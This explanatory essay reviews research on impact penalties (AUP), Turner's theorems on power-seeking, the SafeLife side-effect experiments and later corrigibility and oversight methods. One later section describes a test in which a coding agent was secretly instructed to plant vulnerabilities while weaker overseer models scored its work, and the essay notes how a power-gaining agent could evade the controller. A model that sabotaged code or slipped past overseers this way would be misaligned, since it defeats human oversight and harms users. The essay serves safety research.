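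Turner illustrates this with *StarCraft II*, a strategy game in which players gather resources and fight. An agent plays against an opponent with a fixed strategy, and its reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end of the game. If at least one weight is positive, the agent learns to gather as much of that resource as it can, which requires it to survive. If all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away and doesn't care whether it loses. If all the weights are zero, it learns nothing from training. If each weight were independently as likely to be positive as negative, a quarter of goals would have only negative weights with two resources, but fewer than one in 250 would with eight.

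A commenter objected that negative weights don't always remove the incentive to seek power. If the agent started with a huge stockpile, it might need to construct more buildings to spend it quickly, or to defeat an interfering opponent. Turner agreed that this could happen in other games, but not in the actual game, where the agent starts with few resources and can easily spend them.

The weights that Turner and colleagues drew in SafeLife were all positive. This would make sense if the features were resources, since every auxiliary goal would then reward having more of them. But an autoencoder's outputs usually have no natural direction. If we reversed the sign of one output and adjusted the second network to match, it would reconstruct the pictures equally well. A high value might mean that a pattern is intact or that it's gone, and a positive weight rewards a high value in either case.

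The third gridworld shows how this can affect the penalty. Suppose the agent can wait at the start with both paths open, but can't return once it takes one. It can stop at either cell along its path, and γ is close to 1.

| Distribution of each weight | Average penalty per step for going left | For going right |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

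The two sides are mirror images, and each choice gives up the same number of options. With positive weights, however, every auxiliary goal is best met at the highest coordinates, so giving up the left side doesn't make any of them harder to achieve. Drawing more goals wouldn't help, because the same would be true of them. If the encoder had reversed both coordinates, going left would have been the choice with no loss by these measures.

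Random signs fix this, because each goal is then as likely as its exact opposite. The absolute value in the penalty can't replace them. It counts both gains and losses in the best achievable reward, but a goal with a positive weight on a feature mainly tests whether the agent can raise that feature. The ability to lower it is separate, and testing that requires a negative weight. For the same reason, a designer with a single encoder output could use the output and its negative as two auxiliary rewards, though this requires training a second Q-network.

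### Agents that are not optimal

So far, each agent has made the best choice for its goal. Turner and Tadepalli show that the counting argument needs only a weaker condition they call retargetability, which means that changing a parameter can redirect the agent's choice.

They use a simplified Pac-Man with three final outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. An optimal agent survives in four of the six, and so does an agent that always picks the outcome with the lowest utility, because death is the best outcome in only two assignments and the worst in only two. An agent that is more likely to pick better outcomes, but doesn't always pick the best, is also more likely to survive than die in four of the six.

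Turner and Tadepalli prove this for any way of choosing that depends only on the options' expected utilities, under the same kind of symmetry as before. The result doesn't cover an agent that always chooses death, because changing the utilities can't change what it chooses.

Turner and Tadepalli also strengthen the 2021 results for optimal agents. In a toy world from the earlier paper, an agent can end up in one terminal state for good or stay in any of three others. The original theorem guaranteed that avoiding the terminal state is optimal for at least half of the permutations of a reward function. The new theorem raises this to at least three quarters, because each permutation that favours the terminal state has three counterparts that favour avoiding it. The theorem counts only whole copies of the smaller set, so with three options against two it still guarantees only half. They conjecture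 that the ratio of 3 to 2 also holds.

A related lemma is closer to what AUP measures because it covers average optimal value as well as choices. If one state offers n copies of the feature totals available from another, at least n times as many permuted weight distributions give it the higher feature average as give it the lower one. When the weights are independent draws from one distribution, the first state's feature average is at least as high as the second's, by the same reasoning as for POWER. This rules out the kind of reversal described earlier, but only between states whose feature totals match in this way.

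The main example with feature-based rewards is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. The features are the numbers of keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end. In the first room, the agent can get only a key. If it leaves, it can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. A goal that favours staying for the key therefore has three permuted versions that favour leaving, so at least three times as many goals favour leaving as staying.

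Turner and Tadepalli state this result for all weights, but they prove it only for positive weights. If all the weights are negative, the ideal agent does best by finishing with nothing, which it can do in any room. In their model it would still usually leave the first room, because it picks at random among equally good final screens and most of those are in other rooms. Leaving is a result of this tie-breaking rule and doesn't help the agent achieve its goal.

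The tendency to leave is far stronger without features. If each final screen has its own reward, the guaranteed ratio is roughly the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, which is enormous. The four item counts merge nearly all of these screens, so the guaranteed ratio still favours leaving but falls to 3 to 1.

Learning ability matters too. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, never found the first key, so changing the rewards for items could not change what it learned. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would also find a sword, and swapping the weights of the key and the sword would lead it out of the first room. Turner and Tadepalli expect the later Go-Explore method to be able to explore the whole level, which should bring it closer to the full ratio of 3 to 1. These arguments rest on the game's structure and published scores,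 not on new training runs. They suggest that AUP's auxiliary goals will favour keeping options open only to the extent that the agent has discovered those options during training.

### How far Turner's later objection reaches

The objection quoted earlier comes from a note that Turner added to the 2022 post on features in May 2023. Turner called this work "practically irrelevant to alignment" because reward functions aren't goals and trained agents aren't optimal, warned that the post could harm readers' intuitions, and described the work with Tadepalli as more realistic.

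The first part of the objection comes from Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens the computations that led to that action, but the robot won't necessarily want the reward itself or press the button if it gets the chance.

According to a September 2023 note, the essay addresses methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly. The essay contrasts these with *value iteration*, which stores an estimated value for every state and repeatedly passes value back to the states that lead there. The agent then takes the action with the best estimate. Under this method, a large enough reward on the other side of the world will eventually determine what the agent does here. The distinction isn't sharp, since critics have pointed out that PPO could produce a network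 that learns to plan for reward.

For AUP in SafeLife, Turner and colleagues first trained a separate network to estimate Q-values for the auxiliary reward, then kept it fixed while training the acting agent with PPO. The AUP penalty requires only an estimate of how much of the auxiliary reward the agent could collect, so the argument that rewards aren't goals doesn't undermine it.

The objection does apply to the agent that PPO trains on the penalised reward. Training strengthens whatever computations led to a high reward and a low penalty in the situations the agent met. One agent might learn to preserve its abilities in general, and another to walk around green cells. Both could score equally well in training. They could still behave differently elsewhere, and no theorem about feature goals can distinguish them.

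Assuming optimality is a problem for the penalty itself. Value iteration finds optimal values only with complete information about the world. The essay notes that a real agent that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself, so real agents don't explore that thoroughly. An auxiliary Q-network learns from limited exploration too, so it can easily miss an unusual way of gaining or losing power. If its training data never included leaving the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, nothing in that data would lead it to lower its estimates when the door locked for good, even if most feature goals favoured what was on the other side.

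## What the SafeLife experiments show

A Q-network that has learned from limited exploration can still be accurate enough to reduce side effects. Turner and colleagues showed this in 2020 by training AUP agents to play SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal taken from an encoder. On all four tasks, these agents caused between a quarter and almost three quarters fewer side effects than an ordinary agent. But Turner and colleagues didn't measure POWER, so the experiments don't show whether the auxiliary goal tracked the agent's average ability to achieve goals.

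### The game and its side-effect score

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a game based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three. SafeLife adds an agent that walks around the grid and can create or destroy living cells next to it. The grid also contains walls, crates the agent can push, and spawners that keep producing new cells at random. The agent earns reward for building patterns in blue areas, removing red cells, and reaching the exit.

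Many levels also contain green patterns, which don't affect the reward. These patterns are often fragile, so a careless agent tends to destroy them while pursuing something else. Wainwright and Eckersley thought it essential to leave the green cells out of the reward, because training an agent to avoid a side effect that its reward already penalises would be trivial.

The side-effect score measures how the green cells left after the agent has played differ from those that would have been there if it had done nothing. In Wainwright and Eckersley's version, the score totals the changes needed to turn one arrangement into the other. Moving a cell by d squares counts as tanh(d/5), which is about 0.2 for one square and 0.76 for five, and adding or removing a cell counts as 1. Destroying a stable block of four green cells therefore adds 4. This fits Turner and colleagues' rule of thumb that disturbing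 a green pattern adds about 4 to the score.

If the designers' eventual reward function assigns value to the green patterns, a low score means the agent has protected something needed for a high reward. But the score doesn't measure what the agent can still do. An agent that permanently blocked a corridor with a crate could no longer reach whatever was beyond it, yet would still have a perfect score if the green cells were intact.

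### Building the single goal

To train each AUP agent, Turner and colleagues first had it act at random for 100,000 steps while they collected pictures of the game. They shrank the pictures, converted them to grayscale, and trained an autoencoder to compress each one into a single number and reconstruct the picture from it. That number became the auxiliary reward. The researchers didn't choose what the number should represent, and nothing in the autoencoder's training singled out the green cells.

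For the next million steps, they used a modified version of PPO to train a policy to collect as much of this reward as possible, together with a network that estimated the policy's Q-values. This method estimates values for the policy it is training, so the estimates are close to optimal values only if that policy is close to optimal. The discount factor was 0.97, so a reward 100 steps away counted about 5% as much as an immediate one. The penalty therefore mostly reflected what the agent could do in the next few dozen steps, although episodes could last hundreds.

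In the last 3.9 million steps, the Q-network stayed fixed while a new agent trained on the penalised reward. The penalty weight λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, so that the agent could learn the task before side effects were heavily penalised. If the penalty is too large too early, the agent avoids it by doing nothing.

### Results on the four tasks

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with four other conditions. Two used standard training methods, PPO and DQN, without a penalty. The third used AUP without an encoder. Its auxiliary reward was a *random projection*, a random weighted sum of the brightness values in the shrunken picture. The fourth used PPO with a *state-change penalty*, roughly the number of cells that differed from the start of the level.

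Three of the tasks involved building patterns and one involved removing red cells. For each task, the researchers generated four sets of eight levels and usually trained five agents per condition on each set. They tested each agent on the levels it had trained on.

| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects | AUP with a random projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, easy levels | Higher than PPO's | 27.8% of PPO's | Less reward than AUP, and about as many side effects as DQN |
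| Removing red cells, easy levels | About the same as PPO's | About 75% of PPO's | About the same as PPO on both |
| Building, more green cells | Lower than PPO's | 63% of PPO's | Slightly worse than AUP on both |
| Building, with random spawners | 111% of PPO's | 39% of PPO's | About the same reward as AUP, and 52% of PPO's side effects |

The result with spawners is the most impressive because the researchers had tuned their settings only on the easy building task, and patterns in the levels with spawners keep changing at random. Agents trained with the state-change penalty wandered erratically in those levels and usually earned no reward, presumably because the penalty also counted changes they hadn't caused.

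On two of the four tasks, however, the state-change penalty led to fewer side effects than AUP, although its agents earned less reward. When nothing else in the level is moving, penalising every change is close to penalising the side-effect score itself. Because this penalty reduced side effects more than AUP without measuring ability, a low side-effect score is weak evidence that a penalty tracks POWER.

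The size of AUP's advantage is also uncertain. One of the five NeurIPS reviewers of Turner and colleagues' paper pointed out that several of the main results overlapped heavily, which made their importance unclear. Performance also varied with the set of levels. When the researchers reran the default settings on the easy building task for a later comparison, AUP's side effects were just over half of PPO's, compared with 27.8% the first time.

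Another reviewer asked whether an agent might learn to exploit its one auxiliary goal if it trained longer. The researchers extended three runs per task from 5 million steps to 15 million. Side effects fell a further 12% to 53% on the three tasks without spawners but rose 17% on the one task with spawners. With so few runs, the results show no general tendency to exploit the goal, but they don't rule it out where levels are unpredictable.

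### More features and more goals

Turner and colleagues then varied the settings on the easy building task. They tried encoders with 1, 4, 16 and 64 outputs, each on sets of 8, 16 or 32 levels and on an endless supply of new ones. When an encoder had more than one output, the auxiliary reward was a random mixture of the outputs. In separate runs, they used 1, 2, 4 or 8 auxiliary rewards and tried larger values of λ.

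For each number of levels, even the worst AUP setting caused fewer side effects than PPO. But agents usually caused more side effects when the encoder had more outputs. Turner and colleagues single out an encoder with 16 outputs as an exception. It showed potential to reduce side effects substantially on endless new levels without lowering reward. With a single output, reward fell as the number of levels grew. Turner and colleagues suggest that one number may not be enough to describe so many different levels.

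Using more than two auxiliary rewards also worked poorly. This surprised the researchers, because more rewards had reduced side effects in the 2019 gridworlds without hurting task performance.

The comparison of 1, 2, 4 and 8 auxiliary rewards used the default encoder, which had one output. Every positive multiple of a single feature is the same goal on a different scale, so if the runs followed the paper's description, the eight rewards were one goal, estimated by eight separately trained networks. In that case, the comparison tested the effect of adding Q-networks rather than goals, and its results are not evidence that a broader set of goals makes a worse penalty, which would contradict the theory.

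Extra networks can still do harm. Suppose a step makes no real difference to the auxiliary goal, and each network's estimate of the difference is off by an independent random error with standard deviation σ. With one network, the penalty averages about 0.8σ, but it is close to zero for some harmless steps and much larger for others. With eight networks, the formula takes absolute values before averaging, so the errors don't cancel and the penalty is close to 0.8σ for nearly every harmless step. The agent then receives a roughly constant penalty for doing anything at all.

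The results for larger encoders are hard to interpret because the auxiliary rewards were harder to learn when the encoder had more outputs, so the Q-values were probably less accurate. A reviewer objected that the effect of extra dimensions therefore can't be separated from the effect of a badly trained network.

The strength of the penalty may have changed as well. If the outputs are independent and each has variance 1, a sum of 64 of them with random weights between 0 and 1 typically has a standard deviation 4.6 times that of a single output. At the same λ, the penalty would be several times larger. A stronger penalty should make agents more cautious, so this doesn't explain the extra side effects, but it would mean that the number of features wasn't the only thing changing. The 2019 formula divided the penalty by a scale to avoid this problem, but the 2020 formula does not.

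The sweep also didn't test several features with several different goals, the combination that should work best according to the theory. Runs with a larger encoder still used only one random mixture of its outputs. In the earlier example of two specialised options and a compromise, eight random mixtures were far more likely than one to detect the loss of the compromise. We can't tell from the SafeLife results whether eight different mixtures of 16 features would have worked better than one.

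### Five explanations for the success of one goal

If optimal values are correlated across goals, as Turner and colleagues suspected, destroying patterns would change the optimal value for almost any single goal. On AXRP, Turner gave two simple examples of such a correlation. Dying prevents an agent from doing either of two things, and a speed boost probably helps it do both better.

The choice of goal mattered more than it should have if this correlation were strong throughout SafeLife. With the random projection, the agent earned about as much reward as with the encoder's goal on the task with spawners, but the projection was nearly useless for removing red cells. In response to a reviewer's question, the researchers also tried using the task reward itself as the auxiliary reward. The agent then caused about as many side effects as PPO alone, because changes in its ability to do the task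 didn't correlate with damage to the green cells. At least one natural goal therefore doesn't register the damage. The correlation might still hold for most goals, but two auxiliary goals and one counterexample are too few to show how many.

The same reviewer's more basic objection was that the correlation argument confuses variation between goals with variation between harmful actions. Destroying patterns could lower the value of most goals on average, even if a particular act of destruction doesn't affect a particular goal.

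A simpler explanation is that one-number goals work because a network can learn them. This fits the slower learning with larger encoders and is probably part of why one output beat 64. It can't be the whole explanation, because a network can also learn a goal that no action affects, and such a goal is useless for the penalty. Training the networks for the larger encoders until their estimates were as accurate as those for the one-output encoder would have tested this directly.

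The penalty may also have helped agents learn the task, an effect called *reward shaping*. AUP agents overtook PPO in task reward on two tasks. No penalty can raise the highest task reward available, so PPO alone hadn't found the best policy on those tasks. The AUP agents also reached PPO's final level of reward at about the same time as PPO did, although they started on the task more than a million steps later. Turner and colleagues found this intriguing because designers normally need to know the task to write a useful shaping reward.

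Shaping could reduce side effects indirectly if it makes the agent more efficient, so that the agent has less time to cause damage. On the task with spawners, AUP's episodes were 67% as long as PPO's. If damage were proportional to time, AUP's side effects would have been 67% of PPO's, but they were 39%. On the building task with more green cells, AUP's episodes were longer, at about 780 steps compared with 472, but its side effects were still only 63% of PPO's. Per step, AUP caused about 58% of PPO's damage on the first task and 38% on the second. Efficiency can therefore explain only part of the reduction on the first task and none of it on the second.

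These figures don't rule out a simpler explanation, that the penalty made agents reluctant to act in general. The penalty for doing nothing is always zero, but noisy Q-values make it positive for almost any other action. When the researchers raised λ to 0.5, the agents became more conservative, and at higher values they stopped moving. None of the five conditions tested a penalty of the same average size from a Q-network with random weights, which would have been a useful control.

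The remaining explanation is that the encoder's output happened to reflect the fragile patterns. An autoencoder with one output learns whatever single number best helps rebuild the picture. If this was something like the amount of living matter on the screen, destroying green cells would change it. But Turner and colleagues don't report what the output represented. The encoder's input included only brightness, so its output may not have distinguished green cells well from the grey ones the agent was supposed to build.

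The random projection gives some weight to nearly every part of the picture, so removing a visible pattern almost always changes its output. Yet it did not noticeably change side effects when the task was to remove red cells. Registering the green cells is therefore not enough, because the Q-network also has to predict how an action will change them later, and the resulting penalty has to stand out from the penalties for ordinary moves. The researchers could easily have checked the encoder's goal by deleting green patterns from saved levels and recording how much the estimated Q-values changed.

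The data don't establish which of these explanations is correct, and several could be true together. Learnability is the best-supported explanation for why larger encoders did worse. Why the default goal worked as well as it did is still unknown.

None of them requires the penalty to track POWER, either. Computing POWER in a full SafeLife level is infeasible because it has billions of states. But a four-by-four board with living and dead cells of one colour has 2¹⁶ patterns and 16 positions for the agent, or about a million states. A researcher could solve that board exactly for many random goals and compare the results with the penalty from a small encoder.

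### Attempts to follow up the study

The closest thing to a replication is *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Navigation Environments*, a set of undated slides by Saxena and Crowley, two students at Oregon State University. They trained agents to reach an exit without damaging green cells. They drew their auxiliary rewards from a neural network with fixed random weights, and trained a single network to learn the task and all the auxiliary Q-values together.

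Saxena and Crowley's ordinary DQN agent reached a lowest side-effect score of 5.2, and DQN with AUP reached 3. The combined network reached 2.9 with one auxiliary reward, 2.8 with two, and 2 with four or eight. Scores improved with more rewards, which is the opposite of the trend in the 2020 study and what we might expect if the extra rewards were now different goals. But the evidence is weak because these are the best scores from each condition, and the improvement from one reward to eight is smaller than what disturbing one pattern usually adds to the score. Saxena and Crowley didn't test the building or removal tasks.

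*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) instead trained a separate safety agent on SafeLife's own side-effect signal and then tested it on new levels. This may be a good way to reduce known side effects, but it doesn't test whether an uninformed goal can replace that signal.

### Assuming a diverse set of goals

More recent work has mostly stopped trying to learn auxiliary goals from observations. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* assumes a suitable set already exists. The assistant has five objectives, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. Their weights, α₁ to α₅, are far enough apart that a gain on a lower objective can't make up for a loss on a higher one.

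The low-impact objective is a version of AUP for an assistant that is unsure what state the world is in. It averages the changes in k auxiliary utilities:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\mathbb{E}_{b}\left[u_i(S)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{b'}\left[u_i(S)\right]\right|$$

Here b is the assistant's belief about the state S before acting, and b′ is its belief afterwards. The utilities score the state itself, unlike the Q-values in AUP, which score the best the agent could do from that state. The utilities measure ability only if the designer defines them that way, as Nayebi does with a utility that equals 1 when the off-switch works.

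Nayebi proves that in a single round, an optimal assistant always waits for approval, tells the truth and incurs no impact penalty. The proof holds for any auxiliary utilities the designer picks, and Nayebi says that a diverse set is enough to make actions reversible. But the proof shows only that the penalty is zero, and smashing the vase would also have zero penalty if every utility ignored the vase. Whether the theorem protects the agent's options therefore depends on whether the utilities are diverse enough, and in SafeLife the encoder was supposed to provide that diversity. The impact term also has little effect in this theorem, because the assistant is already waiting and chooses only its message.

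Adding utilities has a drawback here too, because it shrinks the penalty for changing any one of them. If each utility is 0 or 1 and the assistant is certain of the state, changing one of 100 utilities gives a penalty of 0.01. For a task utility between −1 and 1, Nayebi's condition then requires the impact weight α₄ to be more than 200 times the task weight α₅. With ten utilities, it would only have to be more than 20 times.

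A further theorem covers many rounds and learned approximations. It bounds the probability that the assistant acts without approval, lies or has an impact, but its conditions are very restrictive. One requires the safety margin for impact to exceed 2γ/(1−γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor. The margin is less than α₄, and the sum is more than 4α₄ because the three higher weights are each larger than α₄. So 8γ/(1−γ) must be less than 1, which means γ must be below 1/9, whereas SafeLife used 0.97. Nayebi notes a related difficulty when γ is at least 1/2 and suggests limiting the size of rewards to tighten the bound.

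For language models, Nayebi proposes measuring impact as a distance in the model's *latent space*, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text internally. This would be fast because it takes only one pass through the model. But the model can represent two outcomes similarly even when they leave an agent with very different abilities, and the distance between them would then be small. This is the same problem the encoder had, now in a much larger network.

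### Replacing Q-values with overseers' scores

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the AUP penalty and drop the requirement that it measure ability. They replace the auxiliary Q-functions with arbitrary scores q₁ to q_N, which might come from smaller language models reviewing a proposed action. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

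$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

where U is the agent's own preference and a₀ is a cautious default action. After each step, someone observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1, and the method updates the strength of the penalty:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

The penalty grows after a harmful action and shrinks after a harmless one, in steps whose size depends on η. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss approaches the target α or falls below it, whatever situations the agent meets. After t steps, any excess of the average loss over α is at most proportional to 1/t.

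The proof assumes that the default action never causes a loss and that every other action has a positive penalty. The second assumption excludes the worst failure of feature-based AUP, a harmful action with zero penalty. With any positive penalty, a large enough λ makes the agent choose the default. If harmful actions have a penalty of at least κ, and the agent prefers them to the default by at most B, then λ = B/κ is enough.

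The scores can therefore be almost uninformative. If they gave every action except the default the same penalty, the controller would still hold the average loss near its target by making the agent give up on its task often enough. Better scores let the agent do more useful work at the same rate of harm. But the guarantee covers only losses that somebody can observe, and Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. An agent that gained power without causing an immediate loss wouldn't trigger the controller.

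The method was tested on 300 real software problems. A coding agent proposed three solutions to each, and about half the time it had secret instructions to plant a vulnerability in the most thorough one. A weaker model scored each solution ten times, with access to only four other files from the project.

| Method | Vulnerable solutions chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal solution | 0% | 12.0% |
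| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its targets with one to ten overseers, and was more precise with more of them. As in SafeLife, one auxiliary score was enough to reduce harm. Here, this is because the controller adjusts λ to compensate for a weak score. The result doesn't show that one overseer's score represents everything that could go wrong.

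Overman and Bayati also compared their method with ordinary AUP in a gridworld where the agent had to cross areas inhabited by eight species, whose numbers rose and fell with the seasons. Both methods used exact Q-values, and about 23% of steps were harmful under each. Their method, which adjusts λ, earned a reward of 70, while AUP with a fixed λ earned 62. This shows the benefit of adjusting λ, but it isn't evidence for uninformed goals, since each auxiliary reward penalised harm to one species.

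*From Emergence to Reversibility*, a research agenda published in November 2026, cites AUP as a way to preserve a single agent's future options, and proposes preserving a supervisor's ability to intervene in a group of agents instead. It recommends first studying models small enough for researchers to list every dependency between the agents. Researchers could then check directly whether an action had removed one, all or none of the supervisor's options, without relying on a few sampled goals.
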